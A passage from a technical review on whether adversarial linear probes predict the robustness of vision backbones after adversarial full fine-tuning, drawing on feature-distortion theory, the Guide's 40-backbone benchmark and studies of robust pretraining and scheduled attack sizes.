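The middle factor is the model's current error. A new head is random or zero, so its errors are large at first, and gradient descent changes the backbone to reduce errors that come mostly from the head. The last factor, X, confines these changes to directions that occur in the training data. Features in other directions stay the same, while the head adjusts to the changed features. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

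Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, every training input has x₂ = 0, and the single pretrained feature is correct except for its scale, with B = (0.71, 0.71). LP only has to learn the scale, v = 1.41, to predict correctly everywhere. FFT from v = 0 changes v and the first entry of B together, but not the second entry, whose gradient is always zero. With very small steps, it ends at v = 0.88 and B = (1.13, 0.71), which predicts x₁ + 0.62x₂. This is exact on the training data but 38 per cent too low for an input with x₁ = 0. If FFT starts from the probe's v = 1.41 instead, the training error is already zero, so nothing changes.

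Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for this two-layer linear model. When the pretrained features are good enough, the error of FFT on shifted data stays above a positive minimum throughout training, so stopping early does not remove it. The minimum grows with the initial misalignment of the head,

$$\varphi^2 = \big|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\big|,$$

where v₀ is the starting head and v⋆ the ideal one. Probing first makes φ small. Their proof that LP-FT then avoids the error covers only perfect pretrained features, for which the probe alone would already be enough.

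Their experiments with deep networks mostly follow the theory. FFT averaged 85.1 per cent accuracy on images like the training data and 59.3 per cent on ten shifted datasets, compared with 82.9 and 66.2 per cent for LP. LP-FT did best on both, with 85.7 and 68.9 per cent. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, LP-FT moved the features about a twentieth as far as FFT did.

The advantage of linear probing depended on good features. On the shifted images of Living-17, linear probing was more accurate than full fine-tuning with the self-supervised backbone MoCo-v2 (82 against 78 per cent), but less accurate with its weaker predecessor, MoCo-v1 (66 against 71 per cent). MoCo-v2 ranks first under both methods, though its lead shrinks from 16 points with linear probing to 7 with full fine-tuning. Feature distortion therefore tends to harm the better backbone more, which could reverse the order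 of two backbones that start closer together.

### Whether the account extends to attacks

The theory concerns inputs in directions absent from the training data, while an attacker makes a small change in whichever direction does the most harm. Even in the example with two inputs, distortion makes the fine-tuned model less accurate on new inputs but also less sensitive to attack. The fine-tuned model gives x₂ too little weight, so an l2 attack of size ε changes its output by at most 1.18ε, compared with 1.41ε for the probe.

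Later experiments did not confirm that limiting distortion protects against attacks. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) compared the three methods on ResNet-50 backbones with ordinary pretraining. The models were adapted on clean images and attacked with ten steps of PGD, with a perturbation size printed as 2/225, probably a misprint for 2/255. The paper also measured how similar the adapted features were to the pretrained ones, on a scale where 1 means no change.

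| Dataset | Robust accuracy, LP (%) | Robust accuracy, FFT (%) | Robust accuracy, LP-FT (%) | Feature similarity, FFT | Feature similarity, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet (sketches) | 17.7 | 41.6 | 19.3 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | 23.5 | 15.6 | 21.4 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Full fine-tuning distorted the features most on DomainNet, where it was also far more robust than linear probing. Linear probing, which leaves the features unchanged, resisted attacks best only on Living-17. Ten-step PGD is a fairly weak attack, so the full fine-tuning figure for DomainNet may be too high, but Trivedi and colleagues reasonably conclude that limiting distortion is not enough to make a model safe.

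On every dataset, LP-FT falls between LP and FFT, and closer to LP. The inequality for updated features may explain this. LP-FT changes the features less than FFT does, so it should keep more of the probe's behaviour under attack, good or bad. If this pattern holds more widely, a probe should predict robustness better for LP-FT than for FFT from a random head. Three datasets and two backbones are too few to show that the pattern holds more widely.

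Li and colleagues also found that, in standard fine-tuning of their single transformer, robustness to attacks peaked early and then fell, while accuracy on shifted images levelled off. LP had the lowest peak accuracy on shifted DomainNet images, about 61 per cent, and FFT the highest, about 73. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on DomainNet, with LP at 80 per cent and FFT at 56. The backbones may explain the conflict. Kumar and colleagues used CLIP, which learned from a very broad collection of captioned images, and their theory predicts an advantage for LP only when the pretrained features already suit the shifted images.

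Neither theory covers adversarial FFT, where the training attack keeps errors high for much longer. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* attributes the slow start of such training to the attack distorting features that the task needs. At a budget of 4/255, validation accuracy did not pass 5 per cent until around epoch 10 on Caltech, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft, whereas standard fine-tuning improved from the first epoch. The gradient formula suggests that a backbone should keep changing while errors stay large, but no one has proved this for attacked images and deep networks. Starting from a trained head is an obvious remedy. Hua and colleagues do this with an adversarial probe in their robust linear initialisation, which depends on a robustly pretrained backbone.

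## Whether the backbone was pretrained to be robust

A linear probe depends on the robustness of its frozen features, while full fine-tuning (FFT) can add robustness. Robust pretraining should therefore help more under adversarial probing than under adversarial FFT. That difference alone could make the two methods rank a mix of robust and ordinary backbones differently. Experiments confirm that the benefit is larger under probing. The effect on the ranking depends on the choice of robustness score and on how well the fine-tuning recipe works for ordinary backbones.

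### Inherited and acquired robustness

Hua and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the CVPR conference in 2024, divide an adapted model's robustness into a part inherited from pretraining and a part acquired during adversarial adaptation. Training on clean images should add no robustness, so they count whatever their robustly pretrained ViT and Swin keep after standard adaptation as inherited:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \underbrace{R_{\text{std}}}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{adv}} - R_{\text{std}})}_{\text{acquired}}.$$

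R_std and R_adv are the robust accuracies after standard and adversarial adaptation, measured with ten steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Pretraining used a smaller budget, 4/255.

| Backbone and dataset | LP: standard → adversarial (%) | Acquired share, LP (%) | FFT: standard → adversarial (%) | Acquired share, FFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 19.9 → 35.8 | 44.5 | 9.6 → 51.6 | 81.5 |
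| ViT, Caltech256 | 32.7 → 48.2 | 32.1 | 6.4 → 36.7 | 82.5 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 21.9 → 37.3 | 41.3 | 0.9 → 59.1 | 98.4 |
| Swin, Caltech256 | 47.1 → 54.5 | 13.5 | 0.2 → 49.1 | 99.7 |

Adversarial training adds 7 to 16 points to the linear probes and 30 to 58 points to the fully fine-tuned models. But this split between pretraining and adversarial training understates how much pretraining contributes to the fully fine-tuned models. It assumes that adversarial full fine-tuning loses as much inherited robustness as standard full fine-tuning, even though only the adversarial version trains for robustness.

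Comparing backbones gives a better estimate of the effect of robust pretraining than the split does. After adversarial full fine-tuning on Caltech256, a Swin with ordinary pretraining reached 34.8 per cent robust accuracy, while a robustly pretrained one reached 49.1 per cent. Robust pretraining therefore added about 14 points, compared with the split's estimate of 0.2.

### How much robust pretraining helps under each method

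Hua and colleagues made the same comparison for six adversarial adaptation methods. Besides LP and FFT, they tested adapters (small trainable modules in each layer), LoRA (trainable low-rank additions to the attention weights), bias tuning (training only the constant terms) and visual prompt tuning (extra learnable inputs to each layer). The table gives robust accuracy for the Swin backbone.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary pretraining (%) | CIFAR-10, robust pretraining (%) | Caltech256, ordinary pretraining (%) | Caltech256, robust pretraining (%) |
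|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | 51.8 | 59.1 | 34.8 | 49.1 |
| Adapters | 32.8 | 55.7 | 10.3 | 52.7 |
| LoRA | 47.7 | 56.9 | 0.3 | 50.3 |
| Bias tuning | 35.0 | 56.9 | 1.4 | 52.4 |
| Prompt tuning | 35.1 | 57.4 | 18.4 | 53.1 |
| LP | 1.6 | 37.3 | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Full fine-tuning was the most robust method on both datasets when the backbone had ordinary pretraining. With robust pretraining, it was the least robust on Caltech256, and linear probing was the most robust.

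Robust pretraining improved robustness under both LP and FFT for every backbone and dataset, so LP always ranked the robust and ordinary versions of a backbone in the same order as FFT. But the gains were much larger under LP. On Caltech256, robust pretraining added 54 points for Swin under LP and 14 under FFT. For the ViT on CIFAR-10, it added 36 points under LP and 1 under FFT. An ordinary backbone with a better architecture or more pretraining data could easily make up a 1-point disadvantage under FFT, but not a 36-point disadvantage under LP.

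The probe's robust accuracy was of little use for comparing ordinary backbones. Hua and colleagues also tested a ViT with CLIP pretraining. On Caltech256, adversarial probes had a robust accuracy of 0.54 per cent on this backbone and 0.50 per cent on the ordinary ImageNet ViT, close to the 0.4 per cent expected from guessing among 257 classes. After adversarial FFT, the CLIP backbone reached 5.3 per cent and the ImageNet backbone 25.9 per cent. The probes' clean accuracy was not a reliable substitute. The ImageNet backbone was more robust after FFT on both Caltech256 and CIFAR-10, but its probe had the higher clean accuracy only on Caltech256.

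### Where the probe is more robust than full fine-tuning

The next table extends the comparison to five datasets for the robustly pretrained Swin. Its last column shows results for FFT that starts from the probe's head instead of a random one.

| Dataset | Adversarial LP (%) | Adversarial FFT, random head (%) | Adversarial FFT, head from the probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.3 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
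| CIFAR-100 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 37.4 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 24.6 | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| Caltech256 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| Stanford Dogs | 45.5 | 24.8 | 45.6 |

LP beat FFT from a random head on Caltech256 and Stanford Dogs. Dogs is unusually easy for a frozen backbone because its photographs come from ImageNet. The backbone had probably learned most of the breeds during pretraining, which may even have included some of the test images. LP's clean accuracy on Dogs was 91.6 per cent, compared with 65.9 for FFT.

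The probe's lead on Dogs also depended on the size of the attack. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, LP had the highest robust accuracy of the six methods, at 73.5 per cent, compared with 42.5 for FFT. At 8/255, LP fell to 30.9 per cent, still ahead of FFT (20.1) but behind the other four (32.4 to 36.3). Hua and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining budget of 4/255, since a probe gets most of its robustness from pretraining. If backbones had different pretraining budgets, their ranking by probe robustness may therefore change with the attack size.

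To predict when LP would win, Hua and colleagues compared the two methods' relative performance with and without adversarial training. They define transferred accuracy and transferred robustness as

$$\text{acc}^T = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{LP}_{\text{std}}) - \text{acc}(\text{FFT}_{\text{std}})}{\text{acc}(\text{FFT}_{\text{std}})}, \qquad
\text{rob}^T = \frac{\text{rob}(\text{LP}_{\text{adv}}) - \text{rob}(\text{FFT}_{\text{adv}})}{\text{rob}(\text{FFT}_{\text{adv}})}.$$

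For the Swin on CIFAR-10, standard LP was 8.4 per cent less accurate than standard FFT in relative terms, and adversarial LP was 36.9 per cent less robust than adversarial FFT. On Caltech256, standard LP was only 3.3 per cent less accurate, and adversarial LP was 10.9 per cent more robust. A practitioner with a robust backbone could therefore compare the accuracy of standard LP and standard FFT to judge whether adversarial LP is likely to be enough.

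The Pearson correlation of 0.896 between the two measures is less certain than the number of data points suggests. Hua and colleagues paired every LP run with every FFT run on the same dataset, so 11 settings on CIFAR-10 gave 30 points. The points are therefore not independent, and the full set comes from only five datasets.

### Starting full fine-tuning from the probe

The last column of the table shows what Hua and colleagues call robust linear initialisation, which works like LP-FT but uses attacked images in both stages. The second stage can be FFT or another adaptation method.

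It raised clean accuracy by 3.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.4, averaged over four methods and five datasets. FFT gained the most robust accuracy, 6.2 points, but two thirds of that came from Dogs. On Dogs, the model after FFT had the same clean accuracy as the probe and the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack at both attack sizes. Fine-tuning after the probe seems to have changed almost nothing, so the gain on Dogs came from linear probing. On the other four datasets, FFT gained an average of 2.6 points of robust accuracy.

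Starting full fine-tuning from a standard probe's head gave part of the benefit of starting from an adversarial probe's head, and a standard probe takes much less compute to train. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning reached 49.1 per cent robust accuracy from a random head, 52.9 per cent from a standard probe's head and 55.4 per cent from an adversarial probe's head.

As with LP-FT, the probe might predict FFT robustness better when fine-tuning starts from the probe's head. Across the five datasets, rho between LP and FFT robustness rises from 0.2 with a random head to 0.7 with the probe's head. But both values come from ranking five datasets on a single backbone, and Dogs accounts for most of the change.

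### Robust backbones in the 40-backbone benchmark

Hua and colleagues concluded in 2024 that good downstream robustness requires robust pretraining. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gave a more mixed result a year later. Ranked by Borda score, four robustly pretrained backbones, each tested with both losses, take the top eight places after LP-50. Robust backbones still take the top four places after FFT-5, but after FFT-50 the highest-ranked configuration with a robust backbone is ninth. Longer full fine-tuning therefore seems to remove most of their advantage.

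The following table gives the places of the five robust backbones among the 40 TRADES configurations.

| Robust backbone | LP-50, Borda | FFT-50, Borda | LP-50, sum | FFT-50, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 1 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 2 | 19 | 4 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 26 | 18 | 26 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 4 | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| ViT-base | 27 | 25 | 34 | 27 |
| Average place | 7.4 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 19.4 |

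The probe ranks these backbones an average of 12 places too high by Borda score. The average difference is only 1.4 places by sum score, because the probe ranks three backbones too high and the other two too low, and these errors nearly cancel. This fits the evidence that a probe's sum score mostly measures ordinary accuracy. The sum score doesn't favour robust pretraining, largely because it contains so little information about robustness.

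The correlations show the same difference between the scores. They are new calculations from the Guide's ranking tables.

| Backbones | TRADES, sum | Classic AT, sum | TRADES, Borda | Classic AT, Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Without the five robust ones | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Only the five robust ones | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Removing the robust backbones barely changes the sum-score correlations, so the agreement between LP and FFT is not due to them. For the remaining 35 backbones, the approximate 95 per cent intervals for these correlations are 0.64 to 0.90 with TRADES and 0.16 to 0.71 with Classic AT. Also removing EfficientNet-B0 raises the Borda correlation with TRADES further, to 0.76, nearly matching the sum-score correlation. With Classic AT, removing the robust backbones lowers the Borda correlation, because most of them rank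 above average after both LP and FFT.

The correlations within the robust group are too uncertain to show whether researchers can use a probe to choose between two robust backbones. With five backbones, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the rankings would be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Each robust backbone also has an ordinary counterpart in the benchmark with the same architecture and pretraining dataset. With TRADES, the same member of the pair scores higher after both probing and FFT for ResNet-50, DeiT-small and ViT-base. The order changes for ConvNeXt-base, but the two versions differ by only 0.2 after FFT, which could be noise. The reversal is clearer for ConvNeXt-tiny, whose robust version leads by 7.6 to 4.4 after probing but trails by 14.7 to 15.6 after FFT. With Classic AT, its robust version leads by 6.4 to 2.1 after probing and trails by 10.6 to 14.2 after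 FFT. The two versions in each pair also come from different training recipes, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of robust pretraining.

Probes on robust backbones, all pretrained with Classic AT, can also favour the wrong loss. The DeiT-small probe does better with Classic AT than with TRADES, but after FFT the same backbone scores 11.2 with Classic AT and 13.2 with TRADES. The Guide reports that switching to TRADES gave the best result from a robust backbone on five of six datasets, with a p-value of 0.041. However, if both losses were equally likely to win, TRADES would win on at least five of the six datasets with a probability of 0.11, so the evidence that switching generally helps is weak.

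### Why adversarial fine-tuning of ordinary backbones can fail

A robustly pretrained backbone may be more robust than ordinary ones after full fine-tuning only because the training recipe works badly for ordinary ones. Ngnawé et al. examined this possibility in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (September 2025). They fine-tuned ordinary backbones with Classic AT for 50 epochs, first using a fixed attack size.

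Compared with standard fine-tuning, clean accuracy fell by up to 14 per cent even at 1/255, and by at least 10 per cent at 4/255. Stronger attacks delayed the start of learning for longer, and the length of the delay had a correlation above 0.9 with the final loss of accuracy. A difficult task could cause both the delay and the loss, but the results of changing the attack schedule support the view that the delay contributes to the loss.

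Their schedule starts with clean images and raises the attack size gradually to its target ε_g. At epoch t, the attack size is

$$\epsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[2pt] \epsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[6pt] \epsilon_g & t \ge T_2, \end{cases}$$

with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. The backbone therefore adapts to the new task before it has to resist attacks, and the last quarter of training uses the full attack.

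On average over six backbones, the schedule raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 3.5 to 29.8 per cent on Aircraft and from 14.2 to 45.3 per cent on Cars. The gain was only 2.7 points on Stanford Dogs, where the fixed recipe had already worked better. The schedule improved robust accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, and clean accuracy in all 30. Ngnawé and his co-authors tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed recipe and reused them for the schedule, so the tuning did not favour the schedule.

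Increasing the attack strength gradually matters as much as starting with clean images. For a Swin on Cars, switching from clean images to the full attack at epoch 12 left clean accuracy at 1.9 per cent. Increasing the attack gradually between epochs 12 and 37 instead gave 84.7 per cent clean accuracy and 43.2 per cent robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was still 42.0 per cent under AutoAttack, so the result does not seem to be due to a weak test.

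Their explanation is that early in training, the updates that reduce loss on attacked images can conflict with those that teach the task. Under the fixed recipe, the clean and adversarial losses stayed nearly equal for about 20 epochs, and both were hard to reduce. Under the schedule, the model first reached a low clean loss, then reduced the adversarial loss with little harm to the clean loss. Ngnawé and his co-authors present this as an observation about training and leave open whether delayed adaptation is the only cause of the failures.

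### How the recipe changes the ranking

The schedule helps some backbones far more than others, so it changes which one is best. The table shows robust accuracy at 4/255 for three versions of ConvNeXt-base.

| Pretraining | Aircraft, fixed → scheduled (%) | Cars, fixed → scheduled (%) | Caltech256, fixed → scheduled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, ImageNet-1k | 62.0 → 49.7 | 68.4 → 63.9 | 67.1 → 66.9 |
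| Ordinary, ImageNet-22k then 1k | 4.5 → 38.0 | 43.2 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 61.5 |
| Ordinary, CLIP | 2.5 → 50.7 | 1.6 → 74.1 | 42.1 → 52.7 |

With the fixed recipe, the robust version leads on all three datasets and the CLIP version comes last. With the schedule, the CLIP version leads on Aircraft and Cars, but the robust version still leads on Caltech256. If each backbone gets its best recipe, the robust version leads on Aircraft and Caltech256, and the CLIP version leads on Cars. Robust pretraining is therefore often useful but not always necessary.

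The schedule lowers the robust version's robustness on all three datasets, probably because the first 12 epochs are standard fine-tuning, which removed most of the inherited robustness in Hua and colleagues' experiments. Using a single recipe for every backbone can therefore be unfair either to backbones pretrained to be robust or to those that weren't.

Even among the six ordinary backbones, the fixed and scheduled recipes give almost unrelated rankings, so no probe could predict both well. For average robust accuracy over the five datasets, rho between the two recipes is 0.09 at 4/255 and −0.03 at 8/255.

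The same six checkpoints appear in the Guide, so its probes can be roughly compared with these results. The Guide's ranking by sum score under LP-50 with TRADES correlates with robust accuracy at 4/255 with a rho of 0.43 for the fixed recipe and 0.77 for the scheduled recipe. At 8/255, rho is 0.60 for both. These values show no sign that the schedule makes the probe less accurate by improving backbones that the probe ranked low. The evidence is weak, because rho must reach 0.89 to be significant with six backbones, and the two studies share only two datasets, Aircraft and Cars.

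Two recipes can also rank backbones differently when their main settings match. Both studies used Classic AT for 50 epochs with the attack size fixed at 4/255, but rho between the Guide's sum scores and Ngnawé and his co-authors' fixed-recipe robust accuracies is only 0.31 for these six backbones. The CLIP ConvNeXt-base is second of the six in the Guide but fifth in the later study, where it barely learned Aircraft or Cars.

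The different scores and datasets explain some of this, but the hyperparameter search may also matter. The later study's search ran for 30 minutes per configuration and selected for clean accuracy, while the Guide's ran for 140 minutes and selected for low adversarial loss. A backbone that fails under one search may do well under another, so a poor match between linear-probe and full fine-tuning robustness can be due to the fine-tuning recipe as much as the probe.

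## Whether agreement depends on model size

Larger backbones tend to score higher after both linear probing and full fine-tuning. Size differences could therefore make the two rankings agree even if the probe could not distinguish between backbones of the same size. The scores in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* suggest that size explains only a small part of the agreement when the probe is trained with TRADES. They do not establish that agreement becomes stronger or weaker as backbones get larger.

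### Correlations within each size class

The benchmark has three size classes: small (5 to 10 million weights), medium (25 to 30 million) and large (80 to 90 million). The table gives rho between the LP-50 and FFT-50 sum scores within each class, with approximate 95 per cent intervals. Both methods use the same loss. The rho values are new calculations from the ranking tables.

| Size class | Backbones | TRADES | Classic AT |
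|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7 | 0.57 (−0.34 to 0.93) | 0.75 (−0.04 to 0.96) |
| Medium | 14 | 0.68 (0.22 to 0.89) | 0.33 (−0.26 to 0.74) |
| Large | 19 | 0.76 (0.45 to 0.90) | 0.38 (−0.10 to 0.72) |

The correlation rises with backbone size under TRADES but is highest for the small backbones under Classic AT. Neither pattern is reliable, because the intervals overlap heavily. The small and large classes differ by about 0.6 standard errors with TRADES, and the largest gap with Classic AT, between small and medium, is about one standard error.

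A few backbones can also change these figures greatly. Two ordinary versions of ConvNeXt-tiny, one pretrained on ImageNet-1k and one on ImageNet-22k, rank first and second in the medium class after fine-tuning with Classic AT, but tenth and twelfth after probing. Removing them raises rho from 0.33 to 0.76 for the remaining twelve. In the large class, the ViT-base pretrained on both captions and labels ranks fifth after probing with Classic AT and last after fine-tuning, possibly because the fine-tuning failed. Removing it raises rho from 0.38 to 0.51. As with CoaT-tiny in the seven-backbone example, these higher values are not better estimates than the originals.

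The Guide lists the ViT-base pretrained with DINO as large in its summary of backbones but as medium in its ranking tables. The table above counts it as large because a ViT-base has about 86 million weights. If it counts as medium, the TRADES correlations become 0.57, 0.74 and 0.72, so they no longer rise steadily with size. The Classic AT correlations become 0.75, 0.34 and 0.32.

The DINO backbone's size label also affects one of the Guide's findings about size. The Guide reports that performance after FFT-50 improves from medium to large backbones by 80 per cent for self-supervised pretraining on images alone, 43 per cent for supervised pretraining and 12 per cent for robust pretraining. The 80 per cent figure matches the published Borda scores only if the DINO backbone is counted as medium. If it is counted as large, the improvement is just over 40 per cent, about the same as for supervised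 pretraining.

The same rho would not mean the same thing in every size class, because accuracies under different test conditions are less strongly correlated in smaller backbones. After FFT-50, the average absolute correlation is 0.85 for large backbones, 0.68 for medium ones and 0.61 for small ones. Accuracy on clean images is therefore a less reliable guide to accuracy on attacked images when the backbone is small. Since the probe's sum score mostly reflects ordinary accuracy, it may be a weaker indicator of robustness in small backbones than in large ones.

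### Size as a common cause

The average sum scores show how size could create a correlation by itself.

| Size class | LP-50, TRADES | FFT-50, TRADES | LP-50, Classic AT | FFT-50, Classic AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.3 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| Medium | 4.5 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| Large | 5.1 | 14.7 | 4.0 | 11.8 |

The averages rise with model size in every column, so linear-probe robustness could predict fine-tuning robustness fairly well across the whole pool just by ranking large backbones above small ones.

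Comparing the backbones in pairs separates this from the ability to order backbones of the same size. The 40 backbones form 780 pairs, of which 497 are between size classes and 283 are within one. The next table shows how often each selection method picks the backbone with the higher FFT-50 sum score. A random choice would be right half the time.

| Pairs and method of choosing | TRADES (%) | Classic AT (%) |
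|---|---|---|
| Different size classes: higher probe score | 79 | 67 |
| Different size classes: larger backbone | 73 | 73 |
| Same size class: higher probe score | 75 | 64 |

The TRADES probe predicts almost as well within a size class as across classes, so it does more than detect size. Across classes, it is right somewhat more often than choosing the larger backbone would be. The Classic AT probe does worse than choosing by size, so for Classic AT fine-tuning, parameter count would have been the better guide in this benchmark when comparing backbones of very different sizes. The pairs are not independent, since each backbone appears in 39 of them, so gaps of six points could easily be smaller or larger in another pool.

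Correlations support the same conclusion for TRADES. The fine-tuned ranking has a rho of 0.46 with size class alone and 0.77 with the probe ranking over the whole pool. Controlling for size class with a partial correlation lowers the probe's rho only to 0.72.

A stricter comparison uses the nine pairs in the benchmark that share an architecture type and pretraining and differ mainly in size: ConvNeXt-tiny and ConvNeXt-base in four versions, ViT-small and ViT-base in three, the two EVA02 models, and DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small. With TRADES, the larger model scores higher after fine-tuning in seven pairs. The probe ranks seven pairs correctly, including the two in which the smaller model scores higher. With Classic AT, the larger model scores higher in all nine, and the probe again ranks seven correctly. The probe misranks the same two pairs with both losses: the robustly pretrained ConvNeXts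 and the ViTs pretrained only on ImageNet-22k.

### Architecture within the large class

Properties other than size can also raise scores under both methods. Eight of the 19 large backbones are versions of ViT-base, and the other eleven are ConvNeXt, CoAtNet, Swin and EVA02 models. With TRADES, the ViT-base versions average 3.0 after probing and 10.4 after fine-tuning, while the others average 6.7 and 17.8. Much of the 0.76 agreement for large backbones comes from this gap.

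Rho is 0.79 among the eight ViT-base versions but only 0.16 (interval −0.50 to 0.71) among the other eleven. These eleven include the ten best TRADES configurations of the large class after fine-tuning, so they are the backbones a practitioner with enough memory would most want to rank. The TRADES probe identifies most of the ViT-base versions as poor choices, but there is little evidence that it can rank the strong candidates. This split was chosen after the scores were known, and both groups are small, so the difference needs to be tested on other backbones.

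### The largest misses

Four backbones account for 46 per cent of the squared rank differences between the two TRADES rankings. The probe places all four too low.

| Backbone | LP-50 score | LP-50 place of 40 | FFT-50 score | FFT-50 place of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoaT-tiny | 1.5 | 35 | 15.8 | 12 |
| ConvNeXt-base, robust | 3.4 | 25 | 16.6 | 9 |
| CoAtNet-2, ImageNet-12k | 5.0 | 17 | 18.9 | 3 |
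| ViT-base, masked autoencoder | 0.9 | 37 | 10.9 | 24 |

No experiment has isolated the cause of any of these misses, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

CoaT-tiny, which also lowered rho in the seven-backbone example, has a probe that fails even without an attack. Its score is so low that its accuracy on clean and corrupted images can average at most 12 per cent, even if it got every attacked image wrong. One possible reason is that small changes to an image move its frozen features a long way, so a linear head could avoid the TRADES penalty only by giving nearly the same answer for every image. Full fine-tuning can make the features more stable, and after only five epochs of it with TRADES, CoaT-tiny ranks third of the seven small backbones. Another possibility is that a linear head may be unable to separate the new classes using CoaT-tiny's features, attacked or not. High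 clean accuracy from a standard linear probe would rule out this second explanation.

The robust ConvNeXt-base's rank after linear probing depends heavily on the score used. Among all 80 configurations, its TRADES version rises from ninth after FFT-50 to sixth after LP-50 by Borda score, but falls from tenth to 42nd by sum score. At least 536 of the probe's 1,484 Borda points come from attacked images, so the probe keeps some of the backbone's robustness, but its overall accuracy is low. This partly fits the distinction Hua and colleagues draw between inherited and acquired robustness.

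That distinction cannot explain why the smaller robust ConvNeXt has a much better probe. ConvNeXt-tiny and ConvNeXt-base both had robust pretraining on the same dataset, but the tiny version scores 7.6 with a TRADES probe and the base version scores 3.4. After full fine-tuning, the order reverses, with 14.7 for the tiny version and 16.6 for the base version. The base version also lags after five epochs of full fine-tuning, by 3.4 to 6.1, so it may need more updates than a short run provides. The fixed time limit for hyperparameter search could also contribute, because it allows larger backbones fewer trials. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because many large backbones with ordinary pretraining have good probes.

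Two versions of CoAtNet-2 show that such explanations can easily fail. After probing with TRADES, the version pretrained only on ImageNet-12k scores 5.0, and a version trained further on ImageNet-1k scores 7.1. After full fine-tuning, they score almost the same, 18.9 and 18.7. The gap in probe scores may be partly noise. The extra training might have made the features easier for a linear head to use, but ConvNeXt-tiny has a lower probe score with the same kind of extra training (3.7) than without it (6.8), and the extra training makes no real difference to CoAtNet-2 when the probe is trained with Classic AT.

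The fourth miss is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Its probes score 0.87 with TRADES and 0.69 with Classic AT, close to the 0.55 expected from random guessing, yet it reaches 10.9 and 10.7 after full fine-tuning. Filling in images requires detailed information about texture and position, which may help with a new task only after the backbone has reorganised it. But *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) reports 68.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for a standard linear probe with a backbone of this size, so the adversarial loss is probably part of the problem too. Masking alone does not seem to be the cause, since EVA02-base also learned from masked images and has the best TRADES probe in the benchmark.

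With TRADES, the probe's error on the masked autoencoder has little effect within the large class, where the model ranks 18th of 19 after probing and 15th after fine-tuning. The error matters more in a pool of mixed sizes, where the probe ranks the masked autoencoder below most of the small and medium backbones that it beats after fine-tuning.

### Backbones above 90 million weights

The benchmark includes no backbone above about 90 million weights, a size the Guide describes as adequate for small training sets. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares adversarial linear probing with adversarial full fine-tuning on larger backbones. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* mentions no backbone above base size, and Li and colleagues used a ViT-base.

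Larger frozen backbones may not be more robust than smaller ones. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested three sizes of DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, on finding defects in images by comparing their features with those of a few normal examples. With the paper's defence in place, the area under the ROC curve under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 was 76.2 per cent with 22 million weights, 68.0 with 86 million and 69.8 with 304 million. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small changes to the image. But earlier work had found the smallest version best for this method even on clean images, so greater sensitivity to attack may explain only part of the gap. If robustness after full fine-tuning kept improving with size while that of frozen features did not, choosing a backbone by its probe results would lead to one that is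 too small.

The ranking of pretraining methods after full fine-tuning can also change with model size. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* compares fine-tuned masked autoencoders with supervised networks on corrupted ImageNet images. At 86 million weights, the supervised network has the lower error score (45.8 against 51.7). The masked autoencoder has a slightly lower score at 304 million weights (41.8 against 42.3) and a much lower one at 632 million (33.8 against 41.3). Across these three sizes, the masked autoencoder's standard linear-probe accuracy on clean ImageNet images rises from 68.0 to 75.8 and then 76.6 per cent. These tests do not include adversarial attacks.

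Other recent studies cover only one side of the comparison. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) defends DINOv2 models in four sizes, from small to giant, by training ten extra tokens for each. *Dithering Defense* (2026) trains linear heads on DINOv2, mainly the small version, and also tests PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion weights. It notes that adversarially training PaliGemma's frozen image encoder would require retraining the whole model. On the fine-tuning side, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder once and reuses it for several tasks, because adversarial fine-tuning for each task would take too much compute. The compute required may be why the direct comparison is missing for large backbones, although a reliable probe would also save the most compute on those models.

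## Using a linear probe to choose a backbone

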